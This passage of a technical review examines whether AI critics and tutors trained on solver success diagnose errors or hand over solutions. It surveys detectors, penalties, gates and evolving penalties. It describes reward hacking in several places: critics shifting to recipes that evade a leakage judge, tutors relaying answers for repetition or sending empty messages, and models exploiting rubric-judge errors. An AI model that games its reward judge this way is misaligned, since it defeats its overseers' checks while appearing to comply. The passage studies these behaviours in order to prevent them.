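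The message is arguably a diagnosis, because it correctly told the student that the transformations were wrong and that a horizontal flip had misplaced several cells. However, it could have stopped after saying that the arms are rotations, not reflections, and left the student to work out from the examples which rotation belonged to which arm.

The detectors would probably give different results for this message. A search for the output grid would find nothing, and a judge with the narrow rule would pass it. The rule in *EduFair-Bench* and the third part of Kadir's definition would flag it. The weak-model test might too, because the list of rotations makes sense without the student's attempt. The audit did not include ARC puzzles, so the message does not count towards the 5%.

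### Published rates

The available figures differ in what they count, who wrote the feedback and whether anyone was trying to extract the answer.

| Study | Feedback | What counted as leakage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga and colleagues | Hints from tutors that saw the solution | The answer as a separate number | 0.06% to 8.3% of problems |
| Cupiał and colleagues | Comments on failed attempts | One judge: confidential information that trivially helped | At most 5% of messages |
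| Kadir, single responses | Gemini 3.5 tutor without release control | Two of three judges, three-part definition | 30% of 599 responses |
| Kadir, attempts to extract the answer | Tutor without release control | Two of three judges, three-part definition | 9% of 480 conversations |

The narrowest definitions produce the lowest rates. In these studies, models told to withhold the answer rarely state it. How often they hand over a recipe or a decisive step is much less certain, because the measured rate depends heavily on the rule for what counts as a handover and on the judge applying it.

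None of these rates comes from a critic trained on solver success. The closest evidence still comes from the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained without a penalty, but their figures from before and after training do not show when during training its handovers became more common.

No published study appears to report how often a critic hands over solutions at successive points in its training, so nobody can say whether handover emerges early, grows gradually or levels off. Searching critiques for the text of the answer would not be enough alone to find out, because a critic that switched from stating answers to giving step-by-step instructions for reaching them would appear to be improving.

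## Do instructions, formats and filters keep critics to diagnosis?

Because detectors miss many handovers, developers also try to prevent them. The simplest measures keep the solver-success reward but restrict what the critic may write or what the reviser may read. The strictest measure replaces that reward with one that the critic gets only for giving the number of the faulty step. CTRL uses several of the looser measures, and its paper prints three critiques in full, so readers can see what these measures fail to stop.

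### Telling the critic not to solve the problem

Xie and colleagues ask the CTRL critic for constructive feedback and add the sentence "Do NOT provide direct solutions." The critic is rewarded when the solver succeeds, which doesn't enforce that instruction. The penalty for drifting from the critic's starting behaviour gives some protection, but only to the extent that the critic already obeyed the instruction.

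Some models don't follow such instructions even without any training on solver success. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic for mathematics and compared it with other critics of the same size. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is trained to reason at length. It was told to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end of the solution and gave the right answer. The table shows the percentage of problems that two solvers got right after revising the solutions each critic had rejected. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and the AIME problems come from the 2024 and 2025 exams.

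| Critic | 7B solver, MATH500 | 7B solver, AIME | 72B solver, MATH500 | 72B solver, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 6.7 | 77.0 | 11.7 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 72.2 | 8.3 | 76.2 | 13.3 |
| DeepCritic | 77.2 | 11.7 | 82.0 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which often gave the answer | 80.0 | 15.0 | 83.4 | 15.0 |

The critic that gave answers away came first or tied for first in every column of the revision results, although it was second to DeepCritic at finding mistakes. It averaged 63.4 out of 100 on tests of locating the first wrong step, against 67.1 for DeepCritic. Yang and colleagues list its revision results separately as answer leakage, because those results partly reflect how well the critic could solve the problems itself. The AIME gap is only two problems out of 60, so the MATH500 columns are better evidence.

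A critic may check a solution by working through the whole problem, so that its working ends up in the critique. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) separates the working from the critique. Its critic reasons at length, then writes a verdict and a comment, and the reviser receives only the comment. The prompt also forbids the critic to solve the problem or reveal any answer. These measures can stop the critic's working from revealing the answer, but the critic can still put a complete method in the comment.

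### CTRL's three fields and what the critic wrote in them

Every CTRL critique has three fields: an analysis of the attempt, suggestions for improvement, and a verdict. The format has no field for a finished program, and the analysis field at least makes the critic discuss the attempt. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the analysis is true, and the critic can easily put a complete algorithm under "suggestions".

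The first printed critique shows this. In the problem, positive numbers are arranged in a circle, and a string records whether each neighbouring pair is equal (E) or not equal (N). The program must decide whether any set of numbers fits the string. In the analysis, the critic places the fault where the last number meets the first, but explains it only vaguely, writing that the program's final check might fail because of earlier inconsistencies. The critic gives no string on which the program goes wrong.

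In its suggestions, the critic is much more definite. It recommends union-find, a standard way to track which items belong to the same group. It tells the reviser to put positions joined by an E in the same group, check that positions joined by an N are in different groups, and answer yes if there is no conflict. This method is complete and correct. A conflict arises only when the string contains exactly one N, because the Es then force all the numbers to be equal. The reviser only has to write the code, and could do so without reading the analysis or its own first program. Since the critic wrote no code, it arguably obeyed the ban on direct solutions.

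The program's mistake is easier to check in the second printed critique. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The program correctly counts the substrings that meet each condition, then adds the two totals, so it double-counts every substring that meets both. For the string "1" with $k = 1$, it returns 2, although the string has only one substring. The solver made the same mistake when it added 33 and 20 in the counting problem.

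The critic comes close to identifying the double counting when it mentions a failure to consider the overlap. But it also wrongly states that the program overlooks some substrings and that it miscalculates an intersection, which the program never calculates at all. The critic then abandons the program's approach and recommends nested loops that count the zeros and ones in every substring and tally the valid substrings. A reviser that follows this advice will count correctly whether or not it has identified the double counting.

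The recommended method is also slower. On LiveCodeBench, the benchmark this problem comes from, 16.61% of programs timed out after CTRL's critiques, compared with 10.54% of first attempts and 8.93% of programs after critiques from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues suggest that CTRL leads to more comprehensive solutions, which take longer to run. Brute-force replacements would also cause more timeouts, but one printed example isn't enough to tell how often the critic recommended them.

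The third critique is harder to interpret. The exercise, from a set of basic programming tasks called MBPP+, is to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The critique describes the attempt as also requiring even numbers at even positions, but the program printed beside it instead adds up elements of a list, depending on how many stretches of the list contain each one.

The critic may have invented its description, or the paper may show the wrong program, since the printed one doesn't fit the exercise and the description would suit a plausible attempt at it. Either way, the critic's main suggestion, to check directly whether the number at each odd position is odd, restates the task. On an exercise this easy, that reminder could be enough for the revision to succeed, even if the critic had misdescribed the attempt.

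Three examples are too few to estimate how often the critic hands over a method. Xie and colleagues also measured how much the revisions changed the original programs, across many more cases. They standardized variable names so that renaming wouldn't count as a change, then calculated the proportion of matching text between each program and its revision. Identical programs score 1. On CodeContests, mean similarity was 0.482 when the untrained model critiqued its own programs and 0.313 with the CTRL critic. Xie and colleagues conclude that the trained critic is more willing to recommend major changes.

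Frequent handover would produce this result, because a reviser that follows a union-find recipe keeps little of its old program. Good diagnosis would too, because a critic that correctly explains why an approach can't work will cause a rewrite without supplying the replacement. The result could also come from CTRL's first training stage, in which the critic learned to recommend starting over when a program failed every test. The reviser may then have written the new program entirely by itself. A similarity score for the critic after that stage alone would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't give one.

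The measure can also miss handovers, because the revision stays very similar to the original if the critic dictates a change to one line. Comparing the revision with the critique would be a more direct test. Gandhi and colleagues did this by counting the lines their agent had copied.

### Required fields and length limits

A required field can work better if software checks it. In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to comment on each other's answers to science questions. Before writing feedback, the commenting model must copy one key term from the question. A program discards the feedback if the term is missing, too general or absent from the question.

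This step, called feedback anchoring, targets feedback about the wrong subject. With an ordinary prompt, one model had responded to a question about a damped oscillator with remarks on the stability of materials. The program kept 72.8% of feedback in the first round of training and 74.6% in the last. It discarded only about 2.5% because the term didn't appear in the question, and most of the other rejected feedback had a missing, empty or overly general term. Anchoring does little to stop critics from handing over solutions, because a model can copy "divisible" from the counting problem and then write "The answer is 47."

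Byeon and colleagues also ask for three to five sentences of feedback, at most about 80 words. CTRL's limit is much looser, at 768 tokens, and rises to 1,024 in the evaluation. Xie and colleagues list these limits among the technical settings and don't present them as a way to prevent handover. The union-find critique is only about 240 words, so it fits well within both CTRL limits.

Even an 80-word limit would leave room for most recipes. The one for the counting problem, which tells the reviser to add the two counts and subtract the multiples of both, takes 22 words, and the bare answer takes four. Explaining an error often takes longer than stating the answer, so a very tight limit could even push a critic to hand over the answer instead. It can also leave less room for finding the error if the critic reasons in the same text. In *RefCritic*, one critic's average output grew from about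 500 to 3,500 tokens during reinforcement learning, and Tang and colleagues link this growth to its success in locating errors. Limiting only the comment, with unlimited private reasoning, would avoid this problem.

### Filtering the training examples

Developers can also remove bad critiques before training the critic on them. The hints used to produce CTRL's first-stage examples depend on the program's test results. If the program passes some tests, the hint gives a failed input with the expected and actual output. If it crashes, the hint gives the error message. If it fails every test, the hint is to write a brief request to start again, which isn't a diagnosis.

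Xie and colleagues then discard any critique that explicitly refers to the hint. They describe this as a guard against hallucination, meaning claims with no basis in what the model can see. The filter removes critiques with phrases such as "according to the hint", but a critique that never mentions the hint can still use its contents or include a full algorithm. The filter also applies only to the examples for the first stage, not to the critiques that the critic writes during reinforcement learning.

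*RefCritic* uses a larger model to write example critiques, then applies rules to remove those that reach a wrong verdict, don't follow instructions or risk leaking the solution. About 10,000 examples remain. The appendix includes the critique prompt, which forbids exposing answers, but the paper doesn't state the screening rules. If they detect leaks by looking for the final answer, a critique that gives the steps to the solution but not the answer would pass.

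The screening also covers only a small part of the critic's output. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward depends on the verdict and, in the last 300 steps, also on whether the revision succeeds. The critic writes about 307,000 critiques in those 300 steps (128 inputs per step, eight critiques each), and the paper describes no leakage screening for them. Clean examples can make handover rare at the start, but even a low rate produces many handovers across that many critiques.

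### Checking whether the critic solved the problem first

In *RealCritic*, a benchmark by Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), a model critiques a solution and then writes the corrected version itself. The score depends on the corrected answer, so a model could take a different shortcut by ignoring the solution it was given and solving the problem from scratch. Tang, Li and colleagues tried to detect this.

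To catch this, a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reads the critique and rejects it if the critic solved the problem first and added the critique afterwards, or if the critic found the errors but then avoided them by substituting its own solution. In a manual review of 100 critiques, 98% followed the required format, and Tang and colleagues decided that the standard evaluation didn't need to include the check.

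Two violations in a random sample of 100 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. The benchmark covers several models, so one of them could break the rule often even if the overall rate is low. A larger problem is that a model can work out the answer in reasoning it doesn't show, then write a critique that leads to it, so the order of the text need not match the order of the reasoning. The required format also ends with a full corrected solution, so a critique that passes the check still hands over the answer.

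The benchmark's scores suggest that models don't always start from scratch. Alone, Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct solved 86.3% of the questions in MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics problems. When it critiqued and corrected other models' solutions to the same questions, only 38.0% of its answers were right. If it had ignored those solutions, the two scores should have been much closer, unless the format itself caused the drop. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two scores were 95.6% and 86.4%, so starting from scratch is harder to rule out there.

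### Masking the answer in finished feedback

Masking uses a program to edit the feedback before the reviser sees it, so it doesn't depend on the critic following instructions. In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, Jiang and colleagues masked the letter of the correct option for multiple-choice questions and all the listed forms of the answer for trivia questions. The feedback could still contain detailed solution steps.

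For multiplication problems, the program also masked the partial products, since the solver would otherwise only have had to add them up. Jiang and colleagues thus recognised that intermediate results can reveal most of a solution. They could mask the partial products because every multiplication problem breaks down in the same way. For olympiad problems, a program would have to work out which intermediate results matter in each case.

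Byeon and colleagues mask less. Their program removes boxed or bold answer letters and phrases such as "Final answer: B", but it leaves boxed numbers and ordinary references to the options. If option B is 47, a boxed 47 reveals the answer as well as the letter would.

One of their examples also shows that feedback can reveal much of the method even after the answer is removed. A model got a question about the heat capacity of a gas wrong because it treated molecular vibration like rotation. Its partner replied that it should isolate the contribution of vibration from the measured heat capacity. This explains the error well, but it also tells the reviser to subtract the other contributions and attribute the remainder to vibration. The revised answer was correct.

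But masked feedback doesn't guarantee a correct revision. Jiang and colleagues compared each solver's accuracy with what it could have reached by fully using the feedback. After up to ten attempts, even the best solvers remained 15% to 25% below this target on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Two versions of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. But when the problems followed the unfamiliar rules of base-16 arithmetic, no solver exceeded 20% accuracy, even with a worked solution that left out only the products.

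To find out why, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the Claude models never solved. Depending on the task and model, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to the solver's failure to use sound feedback, and at most 30.8% to poor feedback. People who classified a sample of the same problems agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

Some failures are not clearly the solver's fault. In one printed example, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and the solver, Llama-4-Scout, chose wheat. The feedback model told it to look for the crop that first set off the revolution, rather than a widely known crop associated with it later, and the solver chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to feedback, but the feedback included no specific evidence against wheat, and could hardly have done so without pointing to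 the right crop. When a question is about a single fact, a critic that is not allowed to reveal the answer can have very little to explain.

These results suggest that a masked solution is harder to use than one that ends with the answer. If so, the chance $k$ that the reviser successfully copies a solution, from the earlier comparison of handover and diagnosis, would be well below 0.95 on hard problems, and handover would bring less reward. But Jiang and colleagues did not train their feedback model. If a critic were trained on solver success with its answers masked, stating an answer would not increase its reward, but giving a recipe that the reviser could follow still would. Training could therefore shift the critic from giving answers to giving recipes instead of to diagnosing errors.

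### Rewarding only the number of the faulty step

DeepCritic trains the critic without a reviser. The critic comments on each step of a solution, stops at the first wrong one and ends with that step's number, or with −1 if every step is right. The reward is 1 if this number matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Writing out the answer doesn't raise the reward unless working it out helps the critic find the wrong step.

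However, only the reward is limited to the step number. The comments are free text, and the solver read them in the revision tests. A published example shows what they can contain. The problem asks for the smallest sum of four consecutive positive even integers that is a perfect square. The attempt calls the first integer $x$ and the square $y^2$, so $4x + 12 = y^2$. Step 2 is the claim that $y - 2$ and $y + 2$ must both be divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues treat this claim as the error, and the critic correctly returns 2.

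In its comment, the critic sets $y = 2k$ and derives $x = k^2 - 3$. The reviser then only has to try small values of $k$. The first that gives a positive even $x$ is $k = 3$, so $x = 6$ and the sum is 36. The comment therefore supplies most of the solution, although the critic was not directly rewarded for doing so.

The comment's explanation is also wrong. The critic writes that the claim about divisibility is too strong and that $y$ only has to be even. But $x$ is even, so $x + 3$ is odd, and $y^2 = 4(x + 3)$ means that $y$ is twice an odd number. Both $y - 2$ and $y + 2$ are then divisible by 4, as the attempt claims. For the correct answer, where $y = 6$, they are 4 and 8. The claim is true, though one can fault the attempt for not justifying it. This comment would still earn full marks under DeepCritic's reward.

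A developer could block both the derivation and the false explanation by passing on only the number of the first wrong step. For a ten-step solution, the critic could then send only eleven different messages, and it could not convey a method to a reviser that reads them only as step numbers. Of the six measures, only this one reliably prevents handover, but it also removes the explanation that makes feedback a diagnosis. It requires labels for the first wrong step, and it suits a worked calculation better than a program whose whole approach is wrong. The reviser may lose little, since naming only the faulty steps worked almost as well as richer feedback in the *Reasoning Jury* experiment.

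## Can the reward itself penalise handover?

Formats, filters and masks restrict what the critic can write or what the reviser can read, but a handover that gets past them still earns the full reward. Developers can also lower the reward for critiques that hand over the solution, even when the revision succeeds. To do this, they run a leakage judge on each critique during training and use its label to adjust the reward.

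### Penalties and gates

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every critique that the judge flags. A gate cancels the whole reward. With $L(c) = 1$ for a flagged critique and $L(c) = 0$ for any other, the two designs are

$$r_{\text{penalty}} = R(y) - \lambda L(c), \qquad r_{\text{gate}} = R(y)\,(1 - L(c))$$

In the earlier comparison, diagnosis earned an average reward of 0.30 and handover 0.38. Let $q$ be the share of handovers that the judge catches, and suppose for now that it never flags a diagnosis. If each caught handover loses $\lambda$, handover earns $0.38 - \lambda q$ on average, which is less than 0.30 when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.08/q$. The penalty must therefore exceed 0.16 if the judge catches half of all handovers, and 0.80 if it catches a tenth.

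With a gate, the expected reward for handover is $0.38(1 - q)$. This falls below 0.30 once the judge catches more than about 21% of handovers, which even a fairly poor judge might manage. The requirement is much stricter if the critic has the reference answer, because the expected reward for handover before any gate or penalty is then 0.95. A gate then works only if the judge catches about 68% of handovers. A penalty must exceed $0.65/q$, which is 1.30 for a judge that catches half of them, more than the reward for a correct revision.

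A larger penalty can make up for a weak judge, but a gate that sets the reward to zero can't be adjusted in this way. Kadir's panel of judges caught only 10.4% of the leaks that people identified. With a gate based on a judge like that, handover would still receive a reward of 0.34, whereas a penalty of 0.9 would be enough to give diagnosis the higher reward. Developers can strengthen a gate by giving flagged critiques a negative reward instead of zero.

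Neither design works once the critic always hands over the solution. Suppose all eight critiques of an attempt hand over the solution and the judge flags them all. The penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, and group-relative training only compares rewards within the group, so it reinforces the successful handovers as if there were no penalty. The gate makes all eight rewards equal, so the critic learns nothing from the group. Either design is therefore safer to introduce at the start of training, while the critic still writes some diagnoses.

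### False alarms on honest diagnoses

Judges also flag some honest diagnoses. If they do so at a rate $f$, diagnosis earns $0.30 - \lambda f$ with a penalty and $0.30(1 - f)$ with a gate. It then pays more than handover when

$$\lambda > \frac{0.08}{q - f} \quad \text{(penalty)}, \qquad q > 1 - \frac{0.30}{0.38}(1 - f) \quad \text{(gate)}$$

| Diagnoses flagged by mistake | Smallest penalty if the judge catches half of handovers | Handovers a gate must catch | The same, if the critic has the reference answer |
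|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 21% | 68% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 29% | 72% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 37% | 75% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 53% | 81% |

If the judge flags diagnoses as often as handovers, a penalty of any size will fail to favour diagnoses over handovers. The broad rule in *EduFair-Bench* would come close to this if applied to critics, because it would count both "The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice" and "Subtract 6 from your total" as leaks.

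False alarms can also make vague feedback earn more than diagnosis. "Please check your work again" reveals nothing, so the judge has no reason to flag it, and it earns whatever reward the reviser can get by retrying alone. If the penalty is 1 and the judge wrongly flags 20% of diagnoses, each diagnosis loses 0.20 on average. In the earlier model, vague feedback then earns more than diagnosis once unaided retries repair more than 20% of wrong attempts. Without false alarms, that threshold is 60%.

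### Penalising a tutor for leaks

The fullest tests of these rewards come from training tutors. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, whose unpenalised tutor usually gave the solution away, also trained tutors with several penalties. The tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, discussed mathematics problems with a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, which did not change during training. About half of the dialogues started with the student's attempt, which makes them similar to a critic's task. The tutor did not see the answers, but it often had a solution to hand over because it could solve 66% of the problems alone. The student could solve 25%.

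After each dialogue, the student wrote eight solutions with the conversation still in view. The share of correct solutions was the success term, $r_{\text{sol}}$. A judge model then checked the dialogue twice for leakage and twice for helpfulness, which included whether the tutor talked too much. A single rejection triggered the penalty:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{any rejection}]$$

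In the "hard" version, a rejection replaced the whole reward with $-\lambda$, so it acted as a gate with a negative value. The researchers used a different judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, to measure leakage in the final test on 500 new problems. The table shows how much the student's success rate rose after the dialogue and how often the tutor leaked the solution.

| Tutor | Student's gain, in points | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
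|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Hard gate, −1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| Hard gate, no reward for success | 7.6 | 3.4% |

A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leakage and reduced the student's improvement by 5.3 points. Raising it to 1.5 removed most of the remaining leakage and reduced improvement by another 9.7 points. Part of this drop comes from the student copying less, so it overstates how much useful help the student lost. The results between these two settings are uneven. For example, a penalty of 1.0 led to more leaks than 0.75, which may reflect variation between training runs. The table is therefore better evidence for the overall trade-off than for any particular penalty.

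The last row shows the danger of rewarding restraint alone. The tutor trained this way leaked least, but its student improved less than the untrained tutor's student.

The penalties also did not make the tutor better at finding mistakes. On MathTutorBench, a separate test of tutoring skills, the untrained model scored 0.39 out of 1 for locating a student's error. The tutor trained without a penalty scored 0.36, and those trained with penalties of 0.75 and 1.25 scored 0.36 and 0.35. A leakage penalty reduces the reward for handover, but it adds no reward for a correct diagnosis that doesn't lead to a correct revision.

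One printed dialogue shows a further weakness. The problem describes someone who pressed the square-root key instead of the squaring key and got 9. The tutor, trained with a penalty of 0.75, leads the student to calculate $9^2 = 81$, states that 81 would have been the correct answer, and adds that it isn't giving the answer away. The tutor does state an answer, and it is wrong, because the number typed in was 81 and its square is 6,561. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this dialogue as a good example of guidance.

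### A gate with stricter rules

Macina and colleagues replaced the adjustable penalty with gates and a more explicit definition of handover. Their judge rejects a dialogue if the tutor states the final answer before the student has reached it, or names the key method or formula before the student has attempted anything. It also rejects a dialogue if the tutor lays out the whole path to the solution, leaving the student only arithmetic or repetition.

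A hint still counts when it is phrased as a question, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out $x$. This closes a loophole seen in the 2025 study, where tutors with a low penalty gave away parts of the answer as questions such as "2+3=?". The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, is given the correct answer and must quote the offending message. It is run three times, and the majority verdict is used.

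A second gate, with its own three votes, rejects dialogues in which the tutor makes a mathematical error, "corrects" a step that was right, or leaves a student's mistake unaddressed. If either gate rejects the dialogue, the reward is −0.2. Otherwise, the reward is the student's improvement, reduced if the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long.

These rules would suit a critic better than most of the detectors described earlier do. "Subtract 6 from your total" leaves the solver only arithmetic to do, so the judge should reject it, even if it is reworded as "What is 53 minus 6?" "The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice" would probably pass, because the solver has already made an attempt and still has to work out the correction.

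Macina and colleagues also changed how they measure the student's improvement. The student now has to solve a new variant of the problem with the tutor's messages hidden, so stating the answer has no direct benefit. They trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor, each with one part of the design removed, to see what that part did. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label whether each dialogue contained a handover, and these labels never affected the reward. The student's gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved.

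| Version of the tutor | Student's gain | Dialogues with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the same problem, not a variant | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's messages left visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% |

The 13% in the last row is unreliable, because 27% of that tutor's turns reached the student empty and 40% of its dialogues were cut short. In the other rows, the gates seem to have roughly halved handover without reducing the student's gain. But the researchers removed both gates together, so the gate for mathematical errors may account for some of the difference. Each version also comes from a single training run.

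The remaining 31% is surprisingly high. Handover earned the tutor almost no extra reward here, so by the calculation above, any judge that flagged handovers more often than other dialogues should have been enough to discourage it. The training judge may have missed many of the handovers that Gemini caught, or training may have ended too early to remove them, since a typical run lasted only 100 steps.

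For larger tutors, the effect of training depended on how often they handed over solutions beforehand. Training reduced handover from 98% to 32% of dialogues for a 14-billion-parameter model, while the 27-billion-parameter model stayed at 9%.

Macina and colleagues also tested a tutor from the 2025 study. Gemini flagged handovers in 83% of its dialogues, against 93% for the untrained model it came from. The 2025 study had reported 29.3% for the untrained model, so the new test was much stricter. The benefit of the penalty also looks much smaller in the new test.

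### Leakage as one goal among eight

A leakage score can also be one part of a broader reward. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, questioning, adaptation to the student and control of leakage. Its judge counts only premature help as leakage, so it accepts a direct explanation if the student has already tried enough or remains stuck. Unfinished dialogues score zero on all eight qualities, so the tutor can't earn a good leakage score by saying very little.

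With eight scores, the leakage score can get lost in the average. To prevent this, the method compares dialogues within a group on each quality separately, then averages the resulting advantages:

$$A = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=1}^{8} A_k$$

The untrained model scored 63.8 out of 100 for leakage control under the method's own judge. Imitating good dialogues raised this to 75.9. Reinforcement learning without the separate comparisons lowered it slightly, to 74.1, and adding them raised it to 84.7. Further changes, including a penalty for long dialogues, brought the final score to 89.3. Scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro were lower but also rose substantially, from 41.1 to 76.5.

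### What carries over to critics

Tutors and critics have much the same incentive to hand over solutions, so the 2025 experiment is reasonable evidence that a penalty can greatly reduce handover by a critic, and that fewer revisions will succeed as a result. The best penalty size is less likely to be the same for critics, because a critic is often no stronger than its solver and so has fewer correct solutions to hand over.

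The effect on explanations may also carry over to critics, where it would be harmful. In the 27-billion-parameter tutor that Macina and colleagues trained, explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of teaching moves, while requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. That suits a tutor because the student can reply, but a critic usually writes one message and gets no answer. Asking "Why did you add these two numbers?" may point the reviser to the right place, but it doesn't explain the error. A critic's judge would therefore have to allow explanations that a tutor's judge might reject.

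A set-up closer to the critic's comes from Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HiLL, trains a model to write hints after it sees a problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution. A hint that leaks the answer or a key intermediate computation gets a fixed negative reward. Any other hint earns

$$R = \left(1 - \hat{p}^{\,G} - (1 - \hat{p})^{G}\right) \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\hat{\rho}, 0)}{T}\right)$$

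where $\hat{p}$ is the share of $G$ retries that succeed, $\hat{\rho}$ measures how much the correct solutions depend on the hint, and $T$ sets how strongly that dependence counts. The first factor is zero if every retry fails, but also if every retry succeeds. With eight retries, it is 0.99 for four successes, 0.66 for seven and zero for eight. A hint that settles the problem completely therefore earns nothing, even if the leakage check misses it.

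The second factor compares the probability the model assigns to its correct solution with and without the hint. In an example from Xia and colleagues, advising the model to try factoring creates less dependence than writing out the factors. But a good diagnosis also creates dependence. By their formula, before they adjust for length, a hint that raises the success rate from 5% to 60% has a dependence of at least 2.5, whatever it contains. For a hint that raises it to 95%, the minimum is only slightly higher, at 2.9.

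HiLL rewards mixed results because it is meant to train the solver, and group-relative training provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group succeeds. But a critic meant to produce correct revisions would earn nothing under this reward for a diagnosis so clear that the reviser succeeded every time.

### How training gets round a fixed judge

The thresholds above treat the judge's detection rate as fixed. In practice, it depends on which handovers the critic writes, and training changes that.

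Suppose 90% of a critic's handovers state the answer, and the judge catches 95% of those. The other 10% give a recipe for reaching the answer, and the judge catches only 10% of those. Overall, the judge catches 86.5% of handovers, far more than the 21% that a gate needs. But with the gate, stated answers earn only 0.02 on average, while recipes earn 0.34 if they succeed as often as stated answers do. Diagnosis earns 0.30, so training favours recipes over both. As the critic shifts to recipes, the detection rate falls towards 10%. The judge also flags fewer critiques, so the gate looks successful in the training records.

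Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar process outside tutoring. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger models whether the answers met the criteria the judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

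The judges made much the same types of error throughout training, such as crediting a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part, and the model produced more answers that benefited from these errors. A critic could likewise evade a leakage judge just by writing more of the recipes that the judge already misses. The comparison isn't exact, because these judges credited content that was absent, whereas a leakage judge fails by overlooking content that is present.

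Models trained against a judge don't learn to exploit every flaw in it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to find those less closely related to the task. Recipes would probably be among the easiest exploits to find, since CTRL's critic wrote one when nothing penalised it for stating answers.

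Macina and colleagues' tutors exploited other loopholes during development. Some told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it. Hiding the tutor's messages didn't prevent this, because the student's own words stayed visible. Others wrote empty messages, much like the vague feedback described above, and collected the reward for progress the student made alone. The researchers monitored such behaviour by reading dialogues and having a separate judge rate how much of the work the student had done independently.

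A second judge can reveal when training is exploiting the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge is just stricter, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap is a warning sign of exploitation. In a rough version of this check on the *PEARL* results, the gap between the two judges' scores for leakage control narrowed from 22.7 to 12.8 points, so there is no sign that the tutor learned to fool its training judge. However, *Checking the Checkers* covers another experiment in which models trained against judges that reason before scoring produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for testing.

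### Penalties that change during training

Developers can also update the penalties as new exploits appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing, where no program can check the quality of a response. The main reward, $r_{\text{RM}}$, comes from a model trained on human preferences. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for flaws in those that scored well, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every response against the list:

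$$r_t = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \sum_{j} h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows flaw $j$ and 0 otherwise. The method, called Dynalize, removes a penalty from the list when no response in a step triggers it. It does not change the preference model.

Without the penalties, the preference model's scores kept rising while quality on separate tests fell. On a counselling test scored from 1 to 6, the trained model peaked at 3.69 but averaged 3.39 late in training. With Dynalize, the late average was 3.84. On a story-writing test scored out of 100, the late average was 56.0 without Dynalize and 60.8 with it.

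The method can only react to exploits after they appear. In counselling training without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until the method added a penalty for that opening. A critic could take many steps learning to write a new kind of recipe before a penalty discouraged it.

Baldo and colleagues repaired the reward model with about 15,000 additional training pairs aimed at the flaws they had found, then trained a new counselling model against the repaired version. The new model's quality again rose and then fell, and most of its exploits were new. This suggests that a leakage judge retrained to catch one kind of recipe could still miss others.

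Applying the method to critics would require extra care, because diagnoses also score well when they lead to correct revisions. The model that writes the penalties could mistake a precise explanation for an exploit. In counselling, it penalised replies for explaining at length why a technique works, and a similar penalty would discourage the explanations a critic should provide. Developers could test each proposed penalty on a fixed set of honest diagnoses and reject any that flagged too many of them. They might also keep old penalties on the list, since in the story-writing run a penalty for excessive length had to be restored 20 steps after it first appeared.

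## What does changing the reviser reveal about a critic?

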